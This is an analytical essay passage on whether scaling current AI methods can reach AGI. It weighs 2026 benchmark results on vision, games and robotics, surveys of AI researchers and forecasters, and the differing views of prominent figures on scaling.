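A right answer can also come from a shortcut. Many textbooks describe the experiment in which someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall one and asks a child whether the amount has changed. A model trained on these descriptions can answer "no" without using the picture it is given. If the picture shows some of the water landing on the table, the right answer becomes "yes", and a model can detect this only from the picture. Li and colleagues used similar controlled changes, which they call concept hacking. They concluded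 that models rely on shortcuts as they grow and make no progress towards real core knowledge.

Comparing 230 existing models cannot isolate the effect of size, because the large ones differ from the small ones in other ways too. The conclusion is also limited because many models of that period were language models with vision added late, which may make little use of visual input. The fairly small network that Aw and colleagues trained on children's recordings learned several simple physical regularities, so neither great size nor inborn knowledge of objects seems necessary for learning those.

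*BabyVision* (2026) tests vision with as little help from language as possible. It has 388 questions of 22 types, in four groups:

- spotting small visual differences
- following a line or path
- understanding three-dimensional arrangements
- recognising visual patterns

Following one string through a tangle shows why these tasks are hard for a model that reasons in words. A child can follow the string by eye, but a description such as "it goes left, then under another one" stops identifying the string once it crosses another that looks the same. When the test appeared in January 2026, leading models did far worse on it than adults, though several generations of models have replaced them since.

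The games in ARC-AGI-3 can be turned into symbols, so high scores on it don't settle whether the newer models have caught up. ARC Prize published some of Astra's notes, which refer to colours by number and to places by coordinates. One reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A player who can write down the whole scene this way, which would be much harder with a tangle of string, needs little of what *BabyVision* tests.

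The latest results on physical skills are more favourable to scale. RoboDojo tests whether a model can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 64.9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6 per cent about ten weeks earlier, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 also did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company as saying that the model has unscrewed a bottle cap with a real robot and has improved even on robot tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

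If this result holds up, it is evidence against the view that general models need a new kind of world model before they can handle objects. It also fits what Tong and colleagues found, that most of the ability to predict a robot's movements comes from general data. But these are mainly Anthropic's own claims, and the company hasn't said what changed between 5.1 and 5.2. A model that wasn't trained on a particular task may still have been trained on plenty of other robot data. The arm was also simulated, which removes most of the slipping and squashing that make real objects difficult. Two-thirds is a remarkable score for a general model, but a robot helping in a kitchen would need to be more reliable.

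These uneven results explain why Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 both "almost" AGI and "jagged AGI". A job that requires something the model does badly may still need a person.

### Which sceptics were wrong, and about what

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize predicted that AI systems would need far more actions than people, even when they solved a game. It set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for puzzle skill. The prediction clearly failed. With its memory features on, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

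Measured by test scores, current models have reached or passed the human level on ARC-AGI-3, and their mathematics results go well beyond what most people could do. The claim that systems of this general kind could never handle an unfamiliar problem is no longer tenable. We still don't know whether they match people at the jobs and skills nobody has tested. ARC Prize says that Astra is not AGI because the test's games are closed and predictable, with fixed goals, while real work often isn't. Its next test, planned for early 2027, is about inventing new ideas.

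On *learning as much from as little experience*, the result supports Amodei's reply that models learn slowly in training and fast in use. Inside a new game, Astra learned from less experience than people did, measured in actions. That measure excludes the reasoning between moves, as well as the trillions of tokens and the unknown amount of graded practice that came before the game. The result also doesn't refute Sutton's objection that a human-like learner wouldn't need purpose-built practice environments, and the objection would be stronger if Opus 5 trained on games made to resemble the test.

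A game also doesn't test whether learning lasts. Astra's notes and retained reasoning help it during the session, but they don't change its parameters. An employee who had worked out the accounting system on Monday would still know it on Tuesday without being handed Monday's notes. This evidence therefore doesn't show continuous learning, one of the ingredients Hassabis lists as unsolved.

These results don't fairly test LeCun's claim about text, because the leading models also take images as input. Sutskever's call for new ideas is also hard to refute with scores, because the models that achieved them may well have used new ideas. The claim in Transformer's article that there was little hard evidence of scaling coming to a stop has held up better, since later results have added no such evidence.

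These tests barely measure *processing information as people do*, because they score the answer or count the actions. Astra's shorthand doesn't look like anything the human players would have written. In another set-up, Astra could run its own code and built a separate program for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one to handle fights and one to predict the patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened. A person using only her eyes and memory would get through the same maze differently.

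## What researchers expect and what surveys can show

Test scores don't show which input produced the latest gains, so people often turn to surveys of researchers. A survey shows what researchers believe and how much they disagree. It is good evidence about AI itself only if respondents know something relevant that isn't in published results, or have made accurate forecasts before.

### The AAAI survey

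Sceptics cite a result from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) asked 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics, then surveyed the wider AAAI community on the same topics and received 475 responses. About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. Around a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America.

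Machine Learning Times quotes the finding: 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The 76 per cent is probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI, meaning robots and other agents that act in a physical world. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, that would be between about 150 and 260 people, of whom roughly 110 to 200 expressed the doubt. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter that the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired in the AAAI report, had answers from 36 per cent and warns readers to keep self-selection in mind. Fortune (2025) nevertheless took the survey as a sign that most academics in the field agreed with LeCun.

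Press reports also narrowed the question to language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that respondents doubt the scaling of large language models, and The Decoder's title, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also mentions only language models. The question's phrase "current AI approaches" is broader and could include networks trained on video and robots that learn by trial and error. A researcher who expected scaled-up video models to reach AGI would not belong to the 76 per cent, even if she thought language models were a dead end. Taken literally, the result therefore counts against the view that existing methods only need other types of data.

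However, the phrase can be read in different ways. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defines current methods as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". Without such a definition, one respondent might count reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a current approach, while another might count it as the new idea that was needed. DeepSeek had made that method famous weeks before the report came out in March 2025.

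### What the respondents thought was missing

The other answers suggest that many respondents wanted a different method more than different data. The vast majority told AAAI that neural networks alone would not be enough to reach human-level intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* Most wanted to add a good deal of symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts. In the section on reasoning, 61.8 per cent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

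These answers may overstate support for symbolic AI across the field. Of the people who answered the questions on reasoning, 79 per cent said the topic was relevant to their own research, so many were judging the importance of their own speciality.

The questions on embodied AI are more relevant to the dispute about data. Three-quarters of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Only 20 per cent called robotics essential for work on embodied AI, while 52 per cent called it useful, which leaves a large role for simulated worlds.

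The case for bodies in the chapter on embodied AI is again that a learner can test causes by acting instead of only watching. The chapter describes a body as enough for this kind of learning but "not strictly necessary", so a program acting in software could perhaps collect the same type of data.

### Dates for AGI

Other surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive. Since the definitions differ, so do the dates.

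The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on the market, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

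In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers to forecast "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour". The first means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. These forecasts are older than most of the systems in the record of frontier models.

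The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a third group, people who chose to take part in its yearly forecasting exercise. Its definition is an AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

| Forecasters | What must exist | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2116 |
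| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI better at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The AI Impacts forecasts in the first two rows are 69 years apart, which is a strong sign that wording affects the answers. The dates should be much closer, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts also asks some people to name the year by which a milestone has a given chance of being feasible, and others to give the chance that it will be feasible by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both questions.

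The institute's median of 2050 is the date by which experts give AGI a 50 per cent chance, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80 per cent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent. Likewise, the conditional chances of 25 per cent by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065 become about 20 and 60 per cent. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

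Strictly speaking, the panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who is sure it will exist in 2040, but expects colleagues to argue about it for another ten years, should answer 2050. According to a discussion below *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post presenting the panel, a reader found an error involving the framing of a similar earlier question, and the institute revised its report.

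### Why a date doesn't identify the cause

Two researchers could give the same answer to the survey and still disagree about whether scaling present methods is enough to produce AGI. One might expect those methods to achieve it in 2040, once companies have built enough data centres. The other might also expect AGI in 2040, but only because somebody discovers a better way to learn in 2035, after present methods stall in 2030.

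A late date is equally weak evidence against scaling. A forecaster might believe that scaling works but expect a shortage of electricity, or a long delay before companies can sell such a system cheaply enough to meet the institute's cost limit. The AAAI result and the 80 per cent forecast don't conflict either, because a person can doubt that current approaches will produce AGI and still expect somebody to build it by other means before 2100.

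The institute did ask its panel a more relevant question, which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights don't include the results. The most useful survey would ask each researcher for the chance of AGI by 2040 and the chance if nobody introduces a new principle of learning before then. A researcher who answered 50 per cent and 45 per cent would be relying almost entirely on scale. A second pair of questions could test how much the type of data matters to the forecast, by asking about a model trained only on text.

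### How earlier forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters have underestimated progress on at least two tests. In 2022 the institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. One such surprise can be bad luck, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 times.

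The 2026 panel also forecast METR's time horizon, but for 80 per cent success instead of 50. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same experts gave even odds that a model would reach an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. A projection that assumes the horizon kept doubling every four months from May puts it past eight hours by the end of October 2026.

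Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs more. Researchers in the AI Impacts surveys revised their forecasts much faster, bringing forward their date for high-level machine intelligence by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Such a large change in one year makes it hard to treat any single date as settled.

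Forecasters who expect faster progress haven't always overestimated it. According to the AI Futures Project, its forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 and too low on revenue growth, though they overestimated how much the public would care about AI. That record supports their view of short-term progress. Their 2030 forecast also assumes that high benchmark scores will lead to AI that is better at every cognitive task, which their accuracy on benchmarks does not test.

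Individual predictions have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 2024 Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025 (Marcus, 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In his 2025 article he argued that giving models more time to reason would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data. The later success on unfamiliar games suggests that the benefit isn't limited to those two fields. But games also have clear rules and a definite result, so his doubt about open-ended work remains reasonable.

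### Where the prominent figures disagree

Public quarrels about scaling often sound like a contest between two camps. The positions are more varied than that.

| Person | Stated view of scaling | What he thinks is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (2017, restated in 2026) | Clever techniques matter little | His list of ingredients, including broad data |
| Demis Hassabis (December 2025) | At the least a key component, and possibly "the entirety" | Perhaps continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning |
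| Ilya Sutskever (2025) | "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" | New ideas, with no data type named |
| Yann LeCun (2025 and 2026) | Scaling language models won't reach human level | Sights, sounds and actions, and a different architecture |
| Richard Sutton (2019 and 2025) | General methods that exploit compute win | Learning from the results of one's own actions |
| Gary Marcus (February 2025) | "pure scaling has not worked" | "genuinely new ideas", perhaps with scale as a part |

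Only LeCun and Sutton make the type of data central, and they favour different types. Transformer separates LeCun's plan into two bets, one on models that learn how the world works by observing it and the other on learning by trial and error. Sutton's argument from experience depends only on learning by trial and error, which a program can do without visual input.

LeCun also blames the learning method, so a large multimodal model trained with current methods would not satisfy him. Sutskever, quoted in Transformer, says the first age of research ran from 2012 to 2020 and the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. The new age of research he describes still uses big computers, so he is not against compute.

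Some of the dispute is about what "scaling" means. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus uses "pure scaling" to mean adding data and chips, and he treats extra reasoning time as a new thing to scale because adding data and chips had stopped helping as much. Amodei's list includes a training goal that keeps working at any scale, so he can count graded practice as more of the same. When a model improves through graded practice, Amodei can therefore see a success for scaling and Marcus an admission that scaling failed, although they agree about what the developers did.

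In 2022, LeCun publicly mocked Marcus's claim that AI was hitting a wall. By February 2025, he had told AFP that scaling up language models would not reach human level. The two statements are compatible because deep learning as a whole can keep advancing even if one kind of model has a limit.

Amodei and LeCun do disagree about facts. By March 2025, Amodei had said that AGI "could come as early as 2026", according to Fortune. LeCun accepts that language models will become more useful for writing code, but said of this work that "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In November 2026 he was still arguing, from his calculation about a child's vision, that text alone would never be enough. It is hard to refute Amodei's claim, because he said only that AGI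 "could" come that early, or to confirm LeCun's, because it has no end date.

### Who gains from being believed

Nearly all of these people have money or a reputation at stake. Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing hardware, as Fortune points out. Amodei runs a company that sells large models, and Hassabis leads AI research at another. Mercor and its competitors earn more if developers believe progress depends on expert labels.

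Some sceptics also have commercial interests. LeCun's company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, and hopes to work with manufacturers and robotics and biomedical firms. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Academics have a mostly professional stake, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model and a new method would give them more to do. In the chapter that Brooks chaired, 74 per cent of respondents agreed that hype was driving the direction of AI research.

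Financial interests don't explain where the main beliefs came from. Amodei wrote down his hypothesis in 2017, before Anthropic existed. LeCun rejected the scaling of language models while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending heavily on them. He didn't leave until November 2025. Both seem to have chosen their companies because of what they believed. Money is more likely to affect how confidently people state a view and which results they publicise.

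The amounts invested are weak evidence of who is right. Marcus estimated that about half a trillion dollars had been spent on the scaling premise by early 2025, nearly 500 times what AMI raised. But investors can profit from systems that fall far short of human-level cognition, and large companies can back several approaches at once. Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", so dissenters are no longer the only ones pursuing world models. AMI gave no date for its first world model when it announced its funding.
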